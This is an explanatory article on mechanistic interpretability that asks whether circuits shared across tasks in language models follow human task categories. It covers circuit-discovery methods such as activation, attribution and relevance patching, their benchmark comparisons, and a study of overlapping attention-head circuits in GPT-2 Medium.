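# Do shared circuits in language models follow human task categories?

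## Circuits, tasks and the question being asked

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. A single model can add numbers, make verbs agree with their subjects, recall facts and infer what a character in a story feels. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, try to find the internal parts that produce each of these abilities. They often find that seemingly unrelated abilities rely on the same parts.

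In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found an internal unit that is active in two tasks that look different. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024. In one task, the model completes "36+59=" with 95. In the other, which looks like bibliographic memory, it supplies the year, 1995, for a reference to page 837 of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The unit responds when the context calls for adding a number that ends in 6 to a number that ends in 9, and it promotes answers that end in 5. In the reference, the two numbers are the volume, 36, and 1959, the year before the journal began. To check that the unit mattered there, the researchers replaced it with the corresponding unit for 9 and 9, and the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

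They present such cases as existence proofs, and report that their method gives a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they try. The example therefore shows that this kind of sharing happens, but not how common it is or how it is organised. The general question is whether the sharing follows the categories that people use, such as grammar, arithmetic or reasoning about other minds. Most people would not class dating a journal volume as arithmetic, but someone who worked out the year by adding might. This suggests that the answer will depend partly on how people describe the tasks.

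Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, point out that if a model handled every task in its own way, a separate explanation for each task would be no more useful to researchers than the whole model. If circuits are shared along recognisable categories, an explanation found on one task should carry over to related tasks. How circuits are shared also determines whether an engineer can change one ability without affecting others.

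### The parts of a transformer

Most language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes them in the terms that later circuit studies adopt. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an output from the vector and adds it to the vector. The running total, called the residual stream, is the original vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. It does no processing of its own, but it carries each layer's output to later layers. After the final layer, the model converts the total at the last position into a score for each possible next token.

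Layers contain two kinds of machinery. Attention heads move information from one position in the text to another. For position i, a head adds to the residual stream the vector

hᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W xⱼ

where xⱼ is the residual stream at position j, the weights Aᵢⱼ fix how much the head takes from each position, and the matrix W fixes what it takes and in what form it delivers it. In "The keys to the cabinet", for instance, a head might carry the fact that "keys" is plural to the last position, where the model has to predict "are". Several heads work side by side in each layer and their outputs simply add up.

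The other kind is the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, which processes each position separately and is made of many neurons. Each neuron computes one number from the residual stream at its position, and that number determines how much of a fixed vector the neuron adds back. Heads and whole MLP blocks are the field's coarse units, usually called "components". The models of two to four billion parameters in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) have between 234 and 1,188 components but between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons.

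Since every output goes into the same sum, any component can affect any later one. Researchers can therefore draw the model as a graph G = (N, E), with the components as nodes N and the possible routes of influence between them as edges E. A circuit is a small subgraph of G that causally accounts for the model's behaviour on a task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, give the usual condition that the behaviour must survive when everything outside the circuit is disabled. They describe a task as a concept that people define, such as addition, and that has no formal specification. In practice, researchers use a set of prompts and correct answers to stand in for the concept.

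Nodes can also be smaller than components, such as single neurons, but neurons in language models seem rarely to stand for just one thing. Most are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* recounts some of the evidence, including a 2020 study by Geva and colleagues in which neurons of a small language model responded to 3.6 identifiable patterns on average.

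A leading explanation is superposition, which means that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated this in very small networks. They trained a network to compress five quantities into two dimensions and then recover them. Two dimensions have room for only two directions at right angles, and when all five quantities were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was active only rarely, it kept more of them, as directions at oblique angles to each other. These directions overlap, so an active quantity also produces what looks like a faint signal from its neighbours, but this interference is less of a problem when the quantities are seldom active together. The researchers say it is very unclear how much of this applies to real networks.

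Superposition and polysemanticity are separate ideas, though writers often treat them as the same. Suppose a network has two neurons and represents two concepts. The first concept raises the activation of both neurons, and the second raises one and lowers the other. Each neuron is polysemantic because it responds to both concepts, but there is no superposition because the network has as many dimensions as concepts.

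If concepts lie along directions that span multiple neurons, it makes sense to look for those directions, which interpretability researchers call features. They usually find features by training a second network to break the model's activity into many units that are each rarely active. The unit for 6 and 9 in Claude 3.5 Haiku is one of 30 million features that Lindsey and colleagues obtained.

Whether two tasks count as sharing something can depend on whether we compare components or features. Two tasks may rely on quite different features in the same MLP block. A comparison of components will count that block as shared, as Li and Subramani note, but a comparison of features will not.

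### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"These tasks share a circuit" can mean that the tasks depend on some of the same parts, or that those parts perform the same function in each task. Readers may also take it to mean that the sharing follows human categories, so that tasks people group together share more than tasks they keep apart. Evidence for one of these claims is not by itself evidence for the next.

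A hypothetical model with two grammar tasks and two arithmetic tasks illustrates the gaps. The grammar tasks are choosing a verb that agrees with its subject and counting the nouns in a sentence. The arithmetic tasks are adding two numbers and counting the even numbers in a list.

Two tasks can share a part that has a different function in each. Suppose that verb agreement and addition both fail when a researcher disables head 5. The head might carry the information that the subject is plural to the verb's position in the first task, and the last digit of the first number to the equals sign in the second.

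In a different model, the two counting tasks might depend on the same group of neurons, whose activity grows with each item that should be counted. The researcher copies that activity from a sentence with three nouns into a run on a list with five even numbers, and the answer drops from five to three. The shared neurons therefore do the same job in both tasks. If the two grammar tasks share nothing inside this model, and neither do the two arithmetic tasks, then the sharing separates counting from everything else and does not follow the division between grammar and arithmetic.

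For sharing to follow the human categories, the circuits for the two grammar tasks would have to overlap more with each other than with the circuit for either arithmetic task, and likewise for arithmetic. Even then, a shared component might do different things in each task. For example, both grammar tasks might use the same head, which carries a noun's number in one task and its position in the other. A table of overlaps could match the human categories perfectly without showing what the shared head does.

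Similar cases occur in real models. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) gave models identical facts about which arrows join three points A, B and C. They instructed the models to determine either whether a path runs from A through B to C or whether a direct arrow joins A to C. In one model, Falcon-H1-1.5B, changing only the instruction more than doubled the influence of one attention head on a later one. In two larger models, they kept the written instruction the same but altered the model's early internal activity, and the same heads then responded to a different fact. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports that a head reused across tasks often produces a different output in each. However, 73% of the heads of one type studied served the same task under two styles of prompting, and these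 heads produced the same outputs under both.

A part of a model responds to something and brings something about, and one of these can stay the same while the other changes. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a line of code containing (4 + 5) * 3 with 27, Lindsey and colleagues find that its features for 4 + 5 still push towards the answer 9 and also feed the later steps that multiply by 3. The model computes the same sum as in a bare addition problem but uses it differently. Whether this counts as "the same work" depends on how finely one describes it. A description as broad as "moves information to the last position" would make nearly any two uses of a head the same, including the two uses of head 5 above.

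Two tasks may also share components without sharing an algorithm. Several earlier studies, including Merullo and colleagues' comparison of a task about names with a task about coloured objects, treated common components as a sign of a common algorithm. Li and Subramani object that a component may appear in two circuits merely because every task needs it. They found heavy component overlap even between addition and a benchmark of school science questions, which have no obvious algorithm in common.

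### Where the human categories come from

There is no single list of human task categories. Researchers most often take them from everyday language, building a set of prompts for a word such as "addition" or "translation". The model may not treat all the prompts for a word alike. Rai and colleagues find that a circuit from one version of a task can fail to explain the model's behaviour on another version with the same name.

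Linguistics provides finer divisions. BLiMP, a widely used collection of sentence pairs, is organized by grammatical phenomenon, such as subject-verb agreement or when English allows words like "ever". Other benchmarks use categories chosen by their designers, and researchers then add their own groupings. Li and Subramani, for instance, sort six tasks into algorithmic reasoning, retrieval from context and knowledge-intensive questions. This is a sensible way to describe the tasks, but nobody claims that it reflects a division in human cognition.

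The most ambitious source does make such a claim. Brain imaging has identified networks of regions that respond selectively to certain kinds of mental work, and a domain, in the sense used here, is a broad task category taken from research on human cognition. Four networks matter most:

- The language network, in the left frontal and temporal lobes, responds more to sentences than to lists of made-up words whatever the reader has to do with them, as Gao, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks*, confirmed with 52 participants and six reading conditions.
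- The multiple demand network, in frontal and parietal regions, responds to challenging tasks across many sorts of material, and researchers link it to arithmetic, logic and other formal reasoning.
- The theory of mind network supports reasoning about what other people think and feel, and includes an area near the right temporo-parietal junction that becomes active when people read stories about someone's thoughts, as Scholz, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2009), in *Distinct Regions of Right Temporo-Parietal Junction Are Selective for Theory of Mind*, describe.
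- The intuitive physics network supports predictions about how objects will behave, and Schwettmann, Tenenbaum and Kanwisher (2019), in *Invariant representations of mass in the human brain*, found that regions associated with it represent an object's mass in a way that holds across different scenes and materials.

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) assigned 46 tasks to these four networks for their comparison: 8 to language, 20 to formal reasoning, 9 to physical reasoning and 9 to social reasoning. Some tasks came from BLiMP and other existing benchmarks, and the researchers wrote many of the rest. The brain-based categories sometimes differ from ordinary labels. Python is called a language, but reading code draws mainly on the multiple demand network, so the researchers grouped the code tasks with arithmetic.

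The brain evidence supports some assignments more firmly than others. Han and colleagues say that nobody has tested many of their tasks directly against neural responses, and call the assignments well-motivated hypotheses. Giving each task exactly one network is also a problem. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, sentences also engaged the multiple demand network when participants had to answer a question or remember a word. That network seems to respond to difficulty and goals more than subject matter, so "formal reasoning" is a category that researchers have attached to it, and a hard enough grammar task might also belong there.

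Neuroscience doesn't fix the number of domains either. *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026) uses six: sensory, spatial, numerical, reasoning, social and abstract. This was a practical choice, based on how finely the pooled results of many imaging studies can reliably separate areas of the cortex. The scheme has no separate domain for grammar, and it puts arithmetic and logical inference in different domains, whereas Han and colleagues put them in one. Neurons used for both arithmetic and logical inference would therefore be evidence for human-like categories under the four-domain scheme but against them under the six-domain one.

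## Finding the parts of a model that a task depends on

To test any set of categories, researchers first need a circuit for each task. Most follow the same routine. They choose a task, write pairs of prompts for it and keep the pairs that the model gets right. They then score every part of the model for its effect on the answer, keep the parts with the highest scores, and disable parts to confirm that the chosen ones matter. Subject-verb agreement is a good example because many studies include it.

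### Writing paired prompts

In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) give the model the prompt "The keys on the cabinet", which calls for a verb such as "are", and pair it with "The key on the cabinet", which calls for "is". Since the prompts differ in a single word, any difference in the model's activations must come from that word.

The researcher also needs a number for how strongly the model prefers one verb to the other. A common choice is the logit difference

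M = logit("are") − logit("is")

where a logit is the score the model gives a possible next token before it converts the scores to probabilities. If the model handles agreement correctly, M is positive after "The keys" and negative after "The key".

A single pair gives little evidence, so researchers use hundreds. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) use 300 pairs for each of four sentence types to find circuits, then test the circuits on 40 other pairs. The simplest type contrasts "The parents" with "The parent". The others contain a second noun, as in "The secretaries near the cars", so the model has to match the verb to the right noun.

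A circuit is meant to explain something the model does, so looking for one where the model fails is pointless. In a task that asks for the category a word belongs to, Hanna and colleagues drop the prompts on which their model, GPT-2 small, barely favours the right answers, which leaves 198 prompts. This filtering is sensible, but it means the circuit describes how the model handles prompts it does well on.

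Pairs are easy to write for agreement but much harder to write for most other tasks people give a model. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit research, identifies this difficulty as the practical bottleneck that has largely confined the field to a standard set of tasks.

### Patching

Activation patching measures what a part contributes by giving it the wrong input's activation. Suppose the researcher runs the model on both prompts and stores the activations. They then run "The keys" again, but overwrite the output of head 5 with its stored output from "The key". If M drops from 3 to 1, head 5 was carrying much of the information that the subject is plural. The effect of a part n is

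c(n) = M("The keys", with n as on "The key") − M("The keys")

averaged over all the pairs. Here c(n) is −2.

The researcher can also work in the other direction, starting from "The key" and restoring one part to its value on "The keys". Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (*Slaying the Hydra*, 2026) say that the original direction tests whether the part is necessary and the reverse tests whether it is sufficient. The results can differ if the model has backup parts. If head 9 supplies the plural whenever head 5 fails to, patching head 5 alone in the original direction will barely change M, so head 5 will look unimportant.

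Indirect object identification is a much-studied task for GPT-2 small. A typical prompt mentions that Mary and John went to a store and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", which the model should complete with "Mary". One group of attention heads copies the right name to the output, and a backup group takes over if the first is disabled. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the backup heads scored 0.74 under ordinary patching and the main heads only 0.14. When they also held sets of later parts at their original values, so those parts could not compensate, the main heads scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. Even exact patching can therefore misrank parts if it tests them one at a time.

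Activation patching changes what head 5 sends to every later part. Path patching restricts the change to one route (*Unboxing the Black Box*, 2025). To find out whether head 5 affects the verb through head 9, the researcher changes only what head 9 receives from head 5. The input to head 9 is a sum of the outputs of earlier parts, so the researcher can swap one term. Path patching gives scores to the edges of the model's graph as well as its nodes.

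The drawback of patching edges is that it takes a lot of computation. GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, but Hanna and colleagues count 32,491 edges in it. Researchers at first chose by hand which edges to patch. A later method called ACDC automates the choice, but it still needs a separate run of the model for every edge, according to *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024).

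### Estimating the effect of a patch

Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once. It uses the gradient of M, which gives the rate at which M would change if each number in an activation changed slightly. The estimate is

ĉ(n) = (n's activation on "The key" − n's activation on "The keys") · gradient of M at n

with the gradient taken on "The keys". The dot means that one multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the products. Two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which computes the gradients, are enough to score every part.

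Suppose head 5 outputs just two numbers, (3, 1) on "The keys" and (1, 2) on "The key". The difference is (−2, 1). If the gradient is (0.5, −0.2), the estimate is

(−2 × 0.5) + (1 × −0.2) = −1.2

so patching head 5 should lower M by about 1.2. A part scores zero if its activation is the same on both prompts, or if small changes to it would not affect M.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the same calculation to connections. For an edge from part u to part v, it multiplies the difference in u's output by the gradient at v's input.

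These estimates treat M as linear, which it often isn't. Suppose a signal for "plural" has the value 4 on "The keys" and 0 on "The key". M rises by 1 for each unit of the signal until the signal reaches 2, then stays flat. Replacing 4 with 0 would lower M by 2, but the gradient at 4 is zero, so the estimated effect is also zero.

Hanna and colleagues deal with this by averaging the gradient over several points between the two prompts. Their method is edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG:

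score(u→v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ₌₁ᵐ ∇ᵥ M(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))

Here zᵤ and z′ᵤ are the outputs of u on "The keys" and "The key", x and x′ are the token vectors of the two prompts, and ∇ᵥ is the gradient at the input of v. The paper's formula uses −M, which only flips the sign. The token vectors are easy to average, even though no sentence lies halfway between "The key" and "The keys". With the paper's value of m = 5 and a signal that grows evenly along the path, the signal in the example is 0.8, 1.6, 2.4, 3.2 and 4 at the five points. The gradient is 1 at two of these points and 0 at the other three, so it averages 0.4, and the score is −4 × 0.4 = −1.6, compared with a true effect of −2.

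The correction made a large difference for agreement in GPT-2 small. Circuits from plain EAP failed completely until they contained 1,000 edges. EAP had scored the edge from the input to the first MLP block too low, although the model needs that edge. It had also picked many heads with no incoming edges. The researchers had to delete these heads, which left the circuits with 100 and 200 edges empty.

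EAP-IG still only approximates exact patching. Across six tasks, its scores correlated with exact patching scores at above 0.8, always better than EAP's, but the errors in its individual scores were not consistently smaller than EAP's. On the task with Mary and John, circuits found by EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at about 60% of the model's performance, while those found by exact patching soon passed 80%.

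In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured the error of plain attribution patching. Across fourteen combinations of model and task, the average error on the five most important parts was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. They traced most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to a patch. To correct for this, they added the term ½ δᵀHδ, where δ is the difference in activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of M. This cut the 7% error to below 1%, but the 69% error only to 66%.

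*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) describes relevance patching, which keeps the difference in activation used in attribution patching but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation. This older method divides a network's output among its parts, layer by layer, while trying to preserve the total. In practice, relevance patching treats some quantities, such as the attention weights, as constants during the backward pass. It requires the same amount of computation as attribution patching. For the MLP blocks of GPT-2 Large, on 100 pairs like the Mary-and-John one, relevance patching had a correlation of 0.956 with exact patching, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching. The improvement was smaller for attention heads.

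Arora and colleagues applied relevance patching to subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, and found that about 200 neurons accounted for nearly all of the behaviour. They also examined individual neurons as the model read "The secretaries near the cars". At "secretaries" and "near", neurons in the middle layers generally track whether the noun is singular or plural. At "cars", where the model has to predict the verb, neurons in very late layers track whether the verb should be singular or plural.

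### From scores to a circuit

Once every part has a score, the researcher has to decide which parts to include in the circuit. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), which introduced EAP, ranks edges by the absolute size of their scores and keeps the top k. Because this ignores the sign, the circuit can include parts that push towards the wrong verb. Those parts belong in an explanation of how the model handles agreement, even though a circuit without them would do better at the task.

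There is no agreed value for k. Han and colleagues keep the top 0.1% of neurons for each task, and Li and Subramani try between 1% and 30% of parts. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) reports results for three cut-offs: the top 2.5% of edges, the top 5%, and the smallest circuit that preserves more than 85% of the model's performance. A fixed percentage gives every task a circuit of the same size even if one task needs far fewer parts than another, so some circuits include parts that hardly matter. A performance target avoids this, but it produces circuits of different sizes, which are harder to compare.

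Errors in the scores do the most harm near the cut-off. Zhang and Wang describe a head in GPT-2 small that ranks 7th for the Mary-and-John task under exact patching but 27th under attribution patching. A circuit made of the top 20 heads would therefore include this head only if exact patching were used.

The last step is to run the model with parts actually disabled. If the researcher disables everything outside the agreement circuit, the model should still prefer "are" after "The keys", and faithfulness measures whether it does. If the researcher disables the circuit itself, the preference should disappear. Disabling any large set of parts will do some damage, so Li and Subramani compare each circuit with a random set of the same size and the same mix of heads and MLP blocks. They measure accuracy on 200 prompts they did not use to find the circuit.

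"Disabled" can mean several things. Suppose a head outputs 11 on "The keys" and 9 on "The key". Its output is a constant 10, plus 1 for a plural noun or minus 1 for a singular one.

- Zero ablation sets the output to 0. This removes the constant as well as the number, and later parts receive a value they may never meet in normal use. The model can break for that reason alone.
- Mean ablation sets it to the average over many prompts, here 10. The constant stays and the information about number goes.
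- Paired-prompt ablation sets it to 9, its value on the other prompt. The head now sends the signal for a singular subject.

Zero ablation tends to pick out general-purpose components that mean ablation and paired-prompt ablation leave working. In the studies that compare circuits across tasks, the choice of method has so far made little difference to the conclusions. Han and colleagues use paired-prompt ablation and report similar results with zero and mean ablation. Li and Subramani use zero ablation, and their conclusions also hold with mean ablation.

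### What a pair leaves out

A circuit found by comparing "The keys" with "The key" captures the effect of the subject's number, which is only part of subject-verb agreement. Both prompts require a verb, so the parts of the model that prepare for one may have the same activations on both. Because the score depends on the difference in activation, those parts would then score zero, even if the model could not do the task without them.

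Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) say in *MIB* that the second prompt largely defines the task. In the Mary-and-John task, for example, Hanna and colleagues change the second "John" to a third name, which makes "Mary" and "John" about equally likely answers. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues instead swap the two names, which makes "John" the right answer. Patching removes the model's preference for "Mary" in the first case and reverses it in the second. Both studies use the same name for the task, but a part of the model could matter more for one contrast than for the other.

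The choice of M has a similar effect. The logit difference above compares "are" with "is" and ignores all other words. Hanna and colleagues instead take the total probability of verbs that agree with the subject, minus the total for verbs that don't, which makes their agreement task a little broader.

Most studies also look only at the model's prediction of the first token after the prompt. This is enough for subject-verb agreement, where "are" is the whole answer, but it is limiting for tasks with longer answers. Kisako and colleagues ask models to spell out "2 * 1 + 3" as "two times one plus three", but in their main experiments they score only "two". They designed their parsing tasks so that the first token shows the model's decision, and they check the full sequence separately. Proofs, explanations and stories have no such token, and researchers mostly compare tasks with short answers.

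### Shared formats and answer words

Two tasks can also share parts of a circuit for reasons unrelated to the abilities they are meant to test. Suppose a researcher tests agreement by asking "Is 'The keys are' correct? Answer yes or no." and pairs this with the same question about "The key are". They test arithmetic by asking whether 7 + 5 equals 12, and pair this with whether 7 + 6 equals 12. In both tasks, the right answer changes from "yes" to "no". Any part that helps to produce "yes" rather than "no" will have a large difference in activation and a large effect on M in both tasks, so it will rank near the top of both circuits. The researcher could conclude from this overlap that grammar and arithmetic share a mechanism, even if the tasks share only the final step of answering. Using plain completions instead, with "are" against "is" and 12 against 13, would remove this source of overlap.

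Multiple-choice questions raise the same problem. The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues includes colour questions, such as "A box is brown. What color is a box?", and school science questions, both with four lettered options. The answer to a colour question is in the prompt, while a science question calls for knowledge, but the model answers both with a letter. Some of the prompt pairs change only the letters or the order of the options. Both prompts in such a pair have the same scientific content, so patching mostly picks out the parts of the model that find and name the right letter. Li and Subramani include both kinds of question among their six tasks, so overlap between the circuits for these two tasks is weak evidence that the model retrieves knowledge in the same way for both.

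A shared template can have a subtler effect. Words that are the same in both prompts of a pair partly cancel out. Those before the changed word cancel completely, because a language model processes text from left to right. But the model still has to move information from the changed word to the end of the prompt. If two tasks put the changed word in the same slot of the same sentence, the same heads may move that information in both tasks.

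Differences in task format can also hide a shared mechanism. Testing subject-verb agreement with a sentence completion and with a yes/no question might produce quite different circuits, even if the model computes the subject's number in the same way for both.

Researchers can address this by varying the format and the ability separately. Kisako and colleagues include "2 * 1 + 3" with the answer 5, and the same sum in words with the answer "five". These tasks need the same calculation but share almost no vocabulary. A third task, spelling out "2 * 1 + 3", uses the same expression as the first but needs no calculation. The first task's circuit should resemble the spelling task's if circuits follow the symbols, and that of the sum in words if they follow the calculation. When researchers cannot build such sets, they can check afterwards whether similar wording explains the overlap between circuits.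 Han and colleagues did this for their 46 tasks and report that the overlap carries information beyond how similar the prompts are in meaning.

### How the methods compare

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) of Mueller and colleagues gives researchers common prompts, pairs and measures for comparing methods. Its four tasks, which do not include agreement, are the Mary and John task, two-digit arithmetic, the colour questions and the science questions.

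For each method, the benchmark builds circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, and measures the faithfulness f of each. The main score, the circuit-model distance or CMD, is the average gap between f and 1 across sizes:

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

where Cₖ is the circuit with a proportion k of the edges. Zero is best. A companion score, the circuit performance ratio or CPR, is the area under the curve of f, and higher is better.

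Mueller and colleagues found that EAP-IG did best overall. Circuits from paired-prompt ablation beat those from mean ablation, as expected, since the benchmark also tests circuits with paired prompts. The gap could be wide. For example, for EAP on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, CMD was 0.03 with paired prompts and 0.29 with mean ablation.

Exact patching of edges, which the other methods try to approximate, did not always score best. On the Mary-and-John task it scored 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.49 in Qwen-2.5, where EAP-IG scored 0.02. Exact patching is so slow that the researchers ran it on fewer examples, which may partly explain the weaker result. It also tests each edge alone, so it can miss effects that appear only when several edges change together.

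Arora and colleagues later added relevance patching to the comparison for Llama 3.1 8B. The table uses their CMD figures and takes the others from the original benchmark.

| Method | Mary and John | Arithmetic | Colours | Science (easy) | Science (hard) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching, nodes | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
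| Attribution patching, edges (EAP) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Relevance patching, best variant | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

In this model the three edge methods perform similarly, but all three do much worse on the hard science questions than on the Mary-and-John task. Nodes do badly partly because the benchmark counts including a node as including all of its outgoing edges when it measures circuit size.

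In 2025, other teams tried to improve on these results in a shared task. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that two strategies worked well. One team averaged the scores from several methods. Another discarded edges whose scores changed sign between samples of the same task, which might happen if the model handles some prompts differently from others. The first did best on CPR and the second on CMD, and the organisers name no overall winner. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) reports another method that scores about as well as EAP and EAP-IG, with agreement among its tasks.

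Vaidyanathan and colleagues object to both CPR and CMD. CPR is higher for circuits that outperform the full model, which a circuit can do by leaving out the parts that push towards the wrong answer. Both scores also give the step from 1% to 2% of the model the same weight as the step from 50% to 51%, although almost any ranking has recovered the behaviour by then. They show two curves for agreement in Qwen3-1.7B where the method that succeeds only with large circuits gets the better CPR and CMD. Their own measures give more weight to small circuits and count the damage that removing a circuit does to other tasks. By those measures, their method, which scores sets of heads together, did better than EAP-IG on five tasks, including agreement, in three models.

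These scores don't measure whether two methods pick the same parts. Li and Subramani found that EAP-IG and relevance patching often pick quite different parts for the same task, so a difference between two tasks' circuits means little unless the same method produced both.

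## One mechanism behind tasks that look different

The idea that a circuit found on one task can reappear in another comes largely from work by Merullo and colleagues on GPT-2 Medium, a 2019 model with 384 attention heads. They used path patching to compare the circuits for two tasks with no obvious connection.

One was the Mary-and-John task. In one prompt the names are Matthew and Robert, and the model should complete "Robert gave a ring to" with "Matthew". The other was the coloured-objects task, adapted from a large collection of tests for language models. In one prompt, "a blue pencil, a black necklace, and a yellow lighter" are on a table, and the model has to give the colour of the pencil. Each prompt starts with a solved example about other objects, which is enough to make the model always answer with one of the three colours on the table.

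Most people would say the first task is about grammar, or about who did what to whom, and the second is a simple comprehension question. GPT-2 Medium is also much better at the first task. It prefers the right name on all 1,000 prompts, but in the second task it picks the right colour on only 49.6%.

### Two circuits with most of their heads in common

In the names task, some heads first respond to the repetition of "Robert". Among these, duplicate-token heads attend from a word to an earlier copy of it, while induction heads attend to whatever followed the earlier copy. Three inhibition heads in layers 12 and 13 use this signal to make the later mover heads attend less to "Robert". The mover heads copy whichever name they attend to into the output, so with "Robert" suppressed, they copy "Matthew". A negative mover head in layer 19 also attends to the second "Robert" and directly lowers the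 score for "Robert".

In the coloured-objects task, largely the same early heads as in the names task respond to the repetition of "pencil". The repeated word leads to the right answer here, whereas in the names task it is the wrong answer. The question is about the pencil, and content-gatherer heads carry this information to the last position. The mover heads then attend to "blue" and copy it. The two tasks use mostly the same mover heads, though a head that matters most for one may matter less for the other.

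Merullo and colleagues kept the top 2% of heads at each stage of their search. The two circuits together contain 32 heads, and 25 of them (78%) belong to both. Of the other seven, the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head are only in the names circuit, and three content-gatherer heads are only in the colours circuit. The 78% covers only attention heads, because the researchers did not patch the MLP blocks for these two tasks.

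To test whether the content-gatherer heads do what they appear to do, they also blocked three of these heads from attending to the key words of the question. Accuracy fell to 35%, about what the model would get by choosing among the three colours at random. Doing the same to random sets of three heads from the same layers left accuracy at about 50%. This supports their account of the step where the circuits differ, but it doesn't test the heads that the tasks share.

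### Using one task to repair the other

The three inhibition heads are also active on the coloured objects task but don't help. They spread their attention over all three colours and the answer to the solved example, with no preference for the wrong colours. The negative mover head puts most of its attention on the first token of the prompt, which often means that a head is idle. GPT-2 Medium seems to have the parts it needs to suppress the wrong colours but fails to use them.

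Merullo and colleagues therefore set the attention of these four heads by hand. For the pencil question, they split each head's attention equally between "black" and "yellow". Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes. Changing only the inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5%, and changing only the negative mover head raised it to 78.1%.

The gain in accuracy is less impressive because the researchers supplied the information about which colours were wrong. The negative mover head lowers the score of whatever it attends to, so directing it at the wrong colours would help in any case. The result for the mover heads is more informative because the researchers did not intervene on them directly. In the names task, inhibition heads work by changing where the mover heads attend. If the same connection works for colours, the mover heads should attend less to "black"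 and "yellow" after the repair and contribute more to "blue".

After the intervention, the mover heads' attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, their attention to the right colour held steady or rose, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. Among the heads the researchers had not altered, those with the largest original effect on the output tended to gain the most, with a rank correlation of 0.69.

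The repair is stronger evidence than the overlap, since two tasks can share a head that does something different in each. It tested a prediction, based on one task, about how the inhibition heads would affect the mover heads in another. The prediction could have failed, for example if the mover heads responded to the inhibition heads only when the candidates were names. The repair also worked through the heads that the overlap count treats as a difference between the circuits, so the count missed part of what the tasks can share.

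However, the repair worked by setting the inhibition heads' attention artificially. In the unaltered model, these heads make performance on coloured objects slightly worse. Merullo and colleagues suggest that information about which object the question concerns may arrive too late for them to use. The content-gatherer heads that carry it are in layers 11 to 13, and the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13.

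A follow-up study, *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024), suggests why the connection can work for both names and colours. It examined the signal that inhibition heads send to a mover head in GPT-2 Small by replacing the output of an inhibition head with different points along a single line in the residual stream. Points in one direction made the mover head avoid the first name in the sentence, and points in the other direction made it avoid the second, whatever the names were. A signal to avoid the first item could be useful with any list. When the model was asked to recall items from lists of objects, adjusting this mechanism often improved its accuracy by more than 20%.

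The two tasks share the step of choosing one of several candidates from earlier in the text and copying it. People do this whenever they answer a question about a paragraph, but the step has no common name and isn't specific to grammar or reasoning.

### The greater-than task as a contrast

An overlap of 78% would mean little if every pair of circuits in GPT-2 Medium shared that much. To check, Merullo and colleagues found a circuit for the greater-than task in the same model. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model should continue with a number from 33 to 99. Attention heads bring the "32" to the last position, and MLP blocks then do most of the comparison.

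Only four of the 18 components in the greater-than circuit (22%) also appear in the coloured-objects circuit, and three (17%) appear in the names circuit. These percentages are shares of the greater-than circuit, while the 78% is a share of all the heads found in either of the two circuits being compared. Measured the second way, the overlap between greater-than and coloured objects is about 10%.

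The contrast shows that circuits in this model don't always overlap heavily. Li and Subramani's objection that some components serve every task still partly holds, since the same three induction heads contribute to all three circuits. But if such general-purpose heads explained the 78% overlap, the greater-than circuit should have shared far more with the other two.

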